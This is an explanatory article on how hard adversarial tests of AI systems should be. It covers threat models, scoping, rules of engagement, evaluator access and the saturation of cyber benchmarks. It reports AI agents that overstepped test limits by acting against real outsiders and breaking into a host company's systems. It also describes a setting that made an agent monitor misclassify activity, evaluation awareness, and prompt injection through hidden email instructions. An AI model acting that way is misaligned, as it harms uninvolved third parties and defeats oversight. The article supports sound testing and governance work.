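# How hard should adversarial tests of AI systems be? Scope, escalation, stopping and safety limits

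## What is adversarial testing of an AI system?

In adversarial testing of an AI system, people or programs try to make the system fail or cause harm, instead of checking that it works as intended. This is usually called red teaming. Developers of large AI models do it before release, companies do it before they connect a model to their email or customer records, and government institutes do it to learn what help the newest models would give an attacker. The term is used loosely. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as structured testing with adversarial methods, often in a controlled environment and together with the developer, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025)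 describes how Microsoft's red team also imitates ordinary users who run into failures by accident.

Adversarial testing is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to the war games of the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government with a red team playing the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, when it set independent evaluators to look for weaknesses in classified systems, and by the 1990s organisations were hiring "tiger teams" for similar work. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, but few people in the AI field knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year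 later DEF CON, a hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has become too narrow, because red teams once questioned whether a plan made sense at all, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. The criticism has merit, but disputes about how hard tests should be mostly concern this narrower activity of attacking a system that somebody has already built.

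### Which thief does the test imitate?

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, compares designing such a test to hiring a team to break into a bank vault. A bank worried about cat burglars gives the team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about a smooth talker who persuades an employee to open the vault gives it personnel files. Combining the two kits works poorly because a visitor with lockpicks makes employees suspicious. If the team fails with lockpicks and rope, the bank has good evidence that the vault resists burglars, but it has learned nothing about smooth talkers. If they are the likelier thieves, the bank now feels safer than it should.

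A threat model states who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and to whom. It determines which attacks are in scope and which results count as harmful. In one of CSET's examples, an office assistant can read and send email, and an attacker hides instructions in a message so that the assistant sends out company data. A tool that tests for this attack is a poor measure of the risk that the same assistant destroys the company's digital infrastructure on its own while an innocent employee is using it.

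A more sophisticated attack is not necessarily a better test. After work on more than 100 products, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic techniques often work as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that use a model's internal mathematics to compute a damaging input. The mathematical attacks take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems do not provide. A test that relies on them therefore simulates an attacker most customers will never face. Such attacks are realistic for a model that anyone can download, however, because attackers have full access to it, as Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. The developer also cannot fix the copies already in circulation.

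### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

People commission adversarial tests to answer at least three different questions, and "harder" means something else for each of them.

One question is about capability, meaning what the model can do at its best. If a filter blocks a request, the tester learns about the filter rather than the model's ability, so evaluators run safeguards-off tests, in which they disable some of the protective filters. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published in November 2026, gives the same reason and counts such tests among the riskier kinds. Evaluators also work on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, computing time or further training to get a model to show the most it can do. This matters because a model usually runs inside software that plans, calls tools and checks outputs, and ASD stresses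 that it is "the engineered system, not the model alone, that delivers capability". A capability score is therefore a lower bound, since a better-equipped tester might have got more out of the same model.

Much of this testing takes place in computer security, often as capture-the-flag tasks or cyber range exercises. In a capture-the-flag task, the attacker must find a hidden piece of data, the flag, which makes scoring simple. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the attacker has to work from one machine to the next. Testing only individual tasks would have missed most of the change in capability that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found when it tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos in spring 2026. According to the summary in ASD (2026), the model was not dramatically more capable than earlier ones on individual tasks, but it was the first to chain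 such tasks into a complete intrusion, and on some runs it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network.

The first way to make a capability test harder is to make the task harder. AISI's April simulation had a small, weakly defended network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A later range, Zero Energy, has stronger controls and no deliberately planted attack route. AISI gave the models only an objective, which was to gain administrative control of the fictional company's research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, achieved this in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The range clearly separates the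 models, but it is less clear how closely it resembles a real company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the protections in Windows, no person or AI responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Testers also speak of pushing a model harder when they improve the elicitation. This is different from giving it a harder task, because better elicitation tends to raise the model's score rather than lower it. A change in the score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the evaluator changed the task or the elicitation.

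A test of safeguards checks whether the protections hold, so the filters stay on and the tester attacks them. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the outcome the tester defined as failure. A harder test uses a stronger attacker, with more skill, more attempts, better knowledge of the system or an automated tool that generates variations. The forbidden task itself can be trivial. Asking whether anyone at all could break the protection is seldom useful. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, for any output to which a language model gives a probability above zero, some sufficiently long prompt will produce it. They conclude that protections can only increase the effort and resources an attack takes, ideally well beyond what the attacker would gain. A success rate reported without the attacker's effort therefore omits what the customer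 most needs to know.

Behaviour is what a system tends to do when nobody pushes it towards harm. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US agencies, marks the boundary with the word "uninstructed", meaning that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. (The guidance uses "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order directs agencies to use that term, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.) If an assistant leaks files because an outsider hid an instruction in an email, the leak is an instructed action under this definition and concerns safeguards. If the assistant leaks the same files as a shortcut to finishing its task, the leak concerns behaviour.

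To make a behaviour test harder, the tester needs a more demanding situation, with a long task, wide permissions and an obstacle that an unauthorised step would remove. A stronger attacker does not add difficulty and only makes the result less clear. The tester also has to account for evaluation awareness, which is a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. A model that behaves well when it believes this may not behave as well in ordinary use.

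The three kinds of answer do not substitute for one another. A model that refuses to write malicious code may still be able to write it. The Zero Energy runs had safeguards off, so they are not evidence of whether a criminal could get the same work out of the public version. A model that can break into a network may have no tendency to do so unasked. However, a capability test can produce evidence about behaviour by accident. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* (August 2026) described an AISI evaluation meant to measure cyber skill, in which some agents took actions involving real people and organisations that had no part in the exercise.

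### The parties to a test

The customer is the party that commissions the test, usually the developer of the model or an organisation that uses it. The evaluator designs and runs the test, and may work inside the developer or outside it. They agree on a scope, which sets out what the evaluator may test, by what means, and what the evaluator must leave alone. Sinha and colleagues, who want AI testers to adopt the practices of computer security, say the customer should set the goals and grant legal protection to testers who act in good faith, while the evaluator should stay within the agreed bounds and disclose weaknesses responsibly. The outcome often matters a good deal to the customer, because some developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised extra protection.

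Governments have more than one role in adversarial testing. The British government evaluates AI systems through AISI. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture of Zero Energy and used the result to urge British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The US agencies publish guidance for those who train and test the most capable systems.

A test may also reach the servers, accounts or inboxes of outsiders who never agreed to take part. The table of duties in Sinha and colleagues' paper has columns for the host organisation and the red team, but none for these outsiders. NIST, NSA and CISA do recommend setting up channels for affected third parties to report an incident and coordinating with them afterwards. Parnes (2026) objects in an opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, that the guidance still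 leaves victims dangerously exposed.

### How AI differs from ordinary software under test

A conventional security flaw is usually reproducible, meaning that the same steps lead to the same break-in. A language model produces its output partly by chance, so the same prompt may get a refusal now and a harmful answer a minute later. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, a tester who tries it once will almost certainly miss it. Over a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, and an attacker with an automated tool can make many more attempts than that. Testers can repeat each prompt to estimate how often it causes harm. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias, they sent it each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Repetition doesn't explain the failures, however, and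 the same team acknowledges that testers have little insight into why a harmful prompt worked or which other prompts would work too.

AI systems are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often close an ordinary security hole with a small change to the code, but many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of images that an attacker has altered so that a classifier misreads them. Researchers have studied these for over a decade and made little progress against them. The difference is one of degree, since computer security also has flaws that can't be fully fixed, such as Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors. There the industry blocks known attacks, makes new ones harder and adds further layers of defence. A tester's finding therefore usually represents a family of attacks. The developer may block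 the reported attack while similar ones still work, so a single round of testing settles rather little.

The choice of difficulty depends most on whether the AI system can act during the test. An agent is a model that chooses its own steps and has tools to carry them out by itself. For such systems, Sinha and colleagues describe a threat model in which the software itself is the adversary, somewhat like a disloyal employee. In 2025 they judged that misaligned systems posed very little risk for the time being, but the incidents of summer 2026 have made that judgement out of date. An evaluator who tests agents needs containment (technical barriers that keep a system's actions inside the test) and stop conditions (events or results, fixed in advance, that end or suspend the test).

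Containment has to withstand the skill that the evaluator wants to measure. NIST, NSA and CISA tell organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. In Zero Energy, for example, the people who set up the range misconfigured a router, which opened a way to the range's protected services. That mistake only made the result harder to interpret, but a similar one in a test connected to the open internet could let an agent take an action against a stranger that the test's scope did not authorise.

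A test that is too easy therefore misses danger, as single tasks alone would have done with Claude Mythos. A harder test finds more, but its artificial conditions may lead readers to conclude too much. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. Some of the features that make a test realistic also make it dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real targets.

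## How is a test scoped, and who has the last word on its design?

AISI chose to give its agents internet access. Choices like this belong in a scope document, which the customer and the evaluator agree on before the test begins. Without one, even a dramatic failure is hard to use. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an essay from The AI Research Center (TAIRC), gives examples of what an organisation may not be able to say afterwards, such as whether it planned to use the version that failed, whether the safety controls were on, or whether another evaluator could reproduce the result. Without a scope document, a test that finds no failures is even riskier, because people may take it as evidence that the system is safe.

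### From the decision to the report

The document starts by naming a decision and the person who will make it. A customer may be deciding whether to restrict a product, send it back for repair or reject a vendor's claim about it. If nobody is responsible for the decision, the evaluator may deliver a strong report that nobody has a duty to act on.

The decision also determines whether an adversarial test is the right tool. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that outside assessors sometimes only confirm a developer's own assessment by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods, which can involve more reading than attacking. An adversarial test is also a poor way to measure how often ordinary users will encounter a failure. In a pilot that TAIRC describes, the US standards agency NIST had 51 red teamers try to make applications break the rules of set scenarios. NIST stated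 that the exercise did not imitate real use, which it studied separately in field tests.

The next step is to define the threat model, which also determines who should do the testing. A tester skilled at writing unusual prompts may find weaknesses in a scientific assistant's interface but miss a subtle error in its chemistry.

To define the target precisely, the scope document should record the model's version, its standing instructions, the documents it can search, its filters, its memory, its tools and the permissions of the user whose role the tester plays. If the provider keeps any of these secret, the evaluator should report the gap as a limitation instead of guessing. The document should be equally precise about exclusions, stating whether testers may touch live services, create accounts, enter personal data or exceed normal usage limits.

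UK AISI also treats the timing of a test as a design question. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue aims of their own, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage is too late. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, long before any public release. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the earlier testing itself, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

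The document then sets the level of access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the scores it gives to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its training data and the development documents. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) links the choice of level to evaluation awareness, because an evaluator who sees only the outputs cannot easily tell good behaviour from behaviour put on for the test.

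Three further lines cover safeguards, tools and network access, which determine what question the test answers and how much damage it can do. Writing down what the parties agreed isn't enough, because the test may run differently. A commentary in the trade publication SC Media recounts that in one of the summer's incidents, an OpenAI model was told it had no internet access, although the test environment did.

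Time and computing budget limit what the evaluator can find. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers had days with a new model where they once had weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Limited time or computing can make a model look weaker than it is, so readers need to see how much of each was used next to the score.

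The parties should also define success before anyone sees results. TAIRC objects to words such as "unsafe" in a scoring rule because they are conclusions, not measurements. Two people can check and agree on a criterion such as "The agent schedules a payment to an account that is not on the supplier list." Where scoring needs judgement, the document should specify how the judges learn the criteria and settle disagreements.

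Stop conditions cover events such as finding real personal data or affecting an outsider. The document should name the person who can halt the test. It should also specify whether a tester who has confirmed a severe finding may explore it further or must preserve the evidence and wait.

The last lines cover reporting. Exact attack prompts can go into a restricted annex, while the public summary explains the method and its limits. TAIRC also wants the document to state who selected the evaluator, who pays, and who controls publication. These facts help readers judge the findings, and they are also what developers and evaluators have argued about most this autumn.

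### A scope sheet for an invoice agent

In this invented example, a wholesaler wants an AI agent to handle its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and the supplier's record, and puts it in a payment queue for a clerk to approve. The wholesaler hires an outside evaluator, and they agree on the following sheet.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may prepare payments above £5,000 from January. The finance director decides. |
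| Threat model | An outside fraudster who knows a real supplier's name and invoice layout but has no access to company systems. |
| Target | The version planned for January, with its instructions, filters, order database and payment tool, on a copy of the company's systems. |
| Exclusions | The live payment system, the bank and all real suppliers. |
| Access | Black-box. The tester sends invoices and emails and reads the agent's replies. |
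| Safeguards | All on. |
| Tools and network | The agent may use email and the payment tool inside the copy. No internet connection. |
| Contact with real staff | None. |
| Budget | Two weeks, with 200 forged invoices among 800 genuine ones. |
| Success for the attacker | The agent puts a forged invoice in the queue as ready to pay. |
| Stop conditions | A message leaves the copy, or the tester finds real bank details in the test data. The evaluator's team leader halts the test and calls the company's security officer. |
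| Reporting | Full report to the finance director. The evaluator may publish a summary after 90 days. |

The genuine invoices are there because an agent that rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose the agent marks 10 of the 200 forgeries as ready to pay. Its failure rate against this fraudster is 5 per cent, but the company's expected loss is still unknown because a clerk would look at each payment. The share of forgeries that would get past both the agent and the clerks is probably higher than the 0.5 per cent implied by the clerks' record of catching nine in ten. That record comes from a time when clerks checked every invoice themselves, and they may look less closely at one that the agent has already marked as ready. The forgeries that deceived the agent are also likely to be the more convincing ones.

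If one line is changed so that the tester may email and telephone the accounts staff under a false name, success for the attacker now means that a clerk approves the payment. The test then covers the agent and the department together, and attacks could succeed more or less often. Clerks might stop forgeries that the agent missed. But the tester might also phone a clerk, pose as the supplier and get the bank details on file changed. The agent would then find that the forged invoice matches the altered record, and the company would lose money although the agent did exactly what it should.

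A result of 2 per cent in this second test would therefore not show that the agent had improved since the first. The second test is also harder to repeat, because clerks talk to each other and will be on their guard after a few strange calls. The evaluator therefore cannot make 200 independent attempts. The company has to protect the people it deceives, for example by promising not to discipline any clerk who falls for the trick and by explaining the exercise afterwards. The sheet needs new stop conditions, such as a clerk calling the police or the real supplier.

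The finance director is deciding about payments that clerks approve, so the second version fits the decision better. The first is more useful for comparing two agents or checking a repair because the evaluator can easily repeat it under the same conditions. If a report gives only "5 per cent" or "2 per cent" and omits the line about staff, the reader can't tell which version of the test produced the figure.

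### Rules of engagement

Security testers have long used documents like this, which they call rules of engagement. A 2008 NIST guide, which TAIRC takes as its model, describes them as the detailed constraints and permissions that the parties establish before a security test. NIST's template also includes a schedule, the people involved, emergency contacts, procedures for handling data and incidents, and the signatures of those responsible. The signatures matter because breaking in without the owner's permission may be a crime.

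AI red teams have been slow to adopt rules of engagement. Sinha and colleagues cite a review in which none of 99 papers on AI red teaming reported preparing with the host organisation. They add that leading AI providers' usage policies often don't protect researchers who test in good faith. Rules of engagement can provide that protection, and can also set when testers may publish a weakness and who must warn other companies. As an example of what can happen without such rules, Sinha and colleagues describe how researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too.

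Some testers worry that detailed rules make a test predictable. TAIRC agrees that this happens when the rules dictate every prompt. It recommends fixing the target, the permissions and the standard of evidence, and letting testers try whatever they like within those limits. This is a good approach for most tests, but the example of the clerks shows that limiting the permitted methods can rule out the most likely attack.

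The comparison with security testing fails in several places. A security tester usually asks whether an attacker got in or took something, while an AI system can do harm with an answer that is discriminatory, or one that is wrong but sounds authoritative. Whether such an answer harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next, so a security team that writes the rules alone may overlook the people affected. Sinha and colleagues report that some critics go further and want separate centres and reward programmes for AI weaknesses, because they fear that computer security would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reject this view because attackers follow the easiest path, whether it leads through the model or through ordinary software. That is a strong argument for testing the two together, but judging medical advice, for example, still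 requires expertise that a security specialist may not have.

Tests of agents are also harder to keep within scope, because the agent under test hasn't signed the rules. A human tester reads and signs them and can be taken to court for breaking them, but only containment can stop an agent that goes beyond the agreed targets.

### Who decides

The developer has the strongest position in negotiations over a test because it can refuse access, and it often chooses and pays the evaluator. The evaluator contributes knowledge of the methods and a reputation that makes the result more credible. Few organisations are qualified to test the most capable models, so a developer that wants a credible name on the report can't dictate everything. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) nevertheless found the relationship lopsided, with evaluators working without uniform rules and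 facing possible conflicts of interest. An evaluator who hopes for the next contract may also hesitate to insist on a harder test.

Technical means can shift some of this power. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, and so cannot adjust its model to them.

Governments can require a test, but so far they have left most of the design to others. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to using qualified independent evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. But these audits cover compliance with the law, which lets developers describe their own approach to outside testing. The White House accord that six technology companies signed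 in September 2026 is voluntary and, as RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* notes, gives no clear instructions on how the reviews should work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the proposed federal FRONTIER Act partly because it would create a market for verification outside the laboratories.

### Why developers limit access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines the developers' reasons in detail. The most obvious is to protect trade secrets, because evaluators may learn how a company trains its models or where its research is heading, and later work for a rival. Another reason is security. A thief could steal the login details of a poorly protected outside evaluator, and might then take the model's weights or remove its safety controls. Hurel and colleagues, whose study Google supported, count seven kinds of risk, including access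 that continues after the test has ended.

There are also legal and practical reasons. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a breach of its systems, and a court could do the same with an evaluator's notes. While testing remains voluntary, a developer takes on this risk only if it allows outside testing. Supporting an evaluation also takes engineers' and lawyers' time.

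Charnock and colleagues consider most of these problems manageable. Evaluators can use company computers in supervised rooms on the developer's premises, which may be safer than sending credentials over the internet. Evaluators could also be required to wait before joining a competitor, which would be a stricter rule than some of the developer's own staff face. But Charnock and colleagues argue that developers will largely have to accept the risk to their reputation, since a test that could never embarrass them would give no assurance.

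Supervised rooms do not solve the hardest part of the problem, though. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites a person with knowledge of past dealings, who said that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. When they do overlap, somebody has to decide which interest prevails.

### Evaluators inside the company

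Charnock and colleagues favour embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get much the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents. In the first, in March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, which greatly reduced the chance that anyone would monitor that activity. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to see without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

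A second assessment, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, showed the limits of a short visit. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, had six days on site. They could not query the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. On 18 September an association of evaluators published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

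1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on the findings.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. They can publish their findings after a redaction process that has a time limit and protects only a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
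4. Developers do not retaliate against unflattering conclusions, for instance with lawsuits, and evaluators have funding that such conclusions do not endanger.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff. The exceptions protect the data of customers and other third parties.

Many signatories work for evaluators and would benefit from better terms. But the conditions would also require evaluators to disclose their conflicts of interest and give up other significant business with the developers they assess.

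Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), meets much of the list. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to these in public without revealing the redacted content. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so Anthropic has no fee to withhold.

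Anthropic's terms match the forum's letter less closely on access. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. The letter allows for withholding customer data but makes no exception for architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* gives the company's reason, that evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it, so the developer still decides when an evaluator's need is great enough.

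Other evaluators have weaker terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. This tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic defends the approval requirement as a stage in a new working relationship, but the requirement conflicts with the forum's demand for full editorial control.

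Accenture is the more awkward case because Anthropic pays it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. That very likely counts as the "other significant commercial business" that the letter rules out.

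Publication was the most contested point. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports and only redacted confidential information. RBC-Ukraine, summarising Reuters, says that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report, although the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same.

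A contract can't easily guarantee that staff will speak frankly with evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an evaluator would learn less from frightened staff, even with full access to the computers.

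Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Just Security, the law and policy forum that published the article on 22 October, summarises it as a call for more work on a meaningful, viable, effective and transparent system. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, says in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that even with good access, embedded evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to test specific safety claims that the developer has made, so that a negative finding contradicts the company's own statement. For now, the developer picks the evaluators, assigns the tier and decides what stays closed, so it has the last word on most of the design, though METR has won the last word on its own conclusions.

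### Learning later that the test was faulty

Even a perfectly scoped test depends on the evaluator's equipment. This summer several developers' tests went wrong because of the same fault in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside evaluator. The commentary in SC Media argues that most testing contracts could not deal with the discovery of a shared fault. They typically require the evaluator to report an incident in the customer's own test, so a customer may not hear about a fault found in someone else's.

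The commentary proposes three additions to the contract. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, with the version of the test environment, the network access actually in force, the list of targets, and the model and safeguards as they ran. It would have to notify the customer of any serious defect in equipment used in the customer's runs, no matter whose test revealed it. The customer could also ask the evaluator to check all its past runs against the faulty configuration and report the result.

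This could matter to the wholesaler months after the test. Suppose the evaluator tested the invoice agent in March and learns in June that the supposedly isolated test environment could reach the internet. The wholesaler would want to know whether any forged invoices went to a real company whose web address matched that of an invented supplier. In one of the summer's tests, a fictional target shared its name with a real site. The wholesaler would also have to reconsider the 5 per cent, because the agent may have looked up suppliers online and spotted forgeries that it would miss without a connection.

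Large developers can often get such answers through their close ties to evaluators, so the clause would help smaller customers most. It would also press evaluators to keep good records from the start. By the time a fault appears, the logs may have expired, and the people who ran the test may not be the ones who maintain the environment. The commentary proposes no minimum period for keeping records, so a customer would have to negotiate one. The evaluator would also be the first to judge whether a defect was serious enough to report, unless the contract defined that too.

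## Why do customers ask for harder tests, and sometimes for easier ones?

If every agent on the market rejects all 200 of the wholesaler's forged invoices, the wholesaler can no longer use the test to choose between agents, and it doesn't know whether a cleverer forger would get through. Evaluators call such a test saturated. Developers of large AI models have the same problem, and their models saturate new tests within months.

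### Tests that models have outgrown

Anthropic began testing its models' hacking skills in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added further benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as new ones came out and its models improved. For Mythos 5, it used benchmarks including CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether a model can find previously unknown weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that Mythos was the first model to complete every Cybench task, so no later model can score higher on it. OpenAI's models improved just as quickly, with their score on capture-the-flag tasks rising from 27 per cent in August 2025 to 76 per cent in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate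 Cyber-Threats*.

AISI's cyber ranges were supposed to be harder. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, involving about 20 machines, that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was also the first to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower.

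| Reported | Model | Range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
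| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least this large a share of the nine successes almost one time in five by chance. GPT-5.5's result also rose, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in AISI's May results. The success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the newer version of Mythos Preview really was better. Models are clearly improving overall, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing The Last Ones on average, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

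AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But on 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the success rate had jumped from zero to 100 per cent with the Astra models, leaving out one GPT-6 Astra run that an infrastructure fault cut short. The success rate therefore can't show which Astra model is better, though time and cost still can. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429, both more than twice the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and to test models from starting points inside and outside the network, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve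 hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

AISI also uses a set of shorter, separate tasks to estimate each model's time horizon. A time horizon of two hours, for example, means that the model completes 80 per cent of tasks that would take a human expert two hours. The estimate needs tasks that the model sometimes fails, and AISI is running out of them. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, although it uses up to 100 million on its ranges. Without the limit, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

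Longer tasks would help for a while. In February AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months, and the models it tested afterwards beat that trend. At the February rate, doubling the length of the longest task would keep the collection useful for less than five extra months. Software engineering tests also face this problem, as AISI calculates from METR's results that time horizons there double every 4.2 months.

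Saturation is uneven, however. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100 per cent success in two categories of individual tasks, simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting weaknesses. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already reached 94 and 85 per cent. In evasion (avoiding detection), GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51. A customer with these results needs harder tasks in the first two categories, but a better model could still score much higher on the existing evasion tasks.

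### What an easy test leaves open

Customers also want harder tests because an easy one can miss a danger. In April Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, a test range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary computer systems. The newer checkpoint finished the range a month later, so a customer reassured by the first result would have been wrong.

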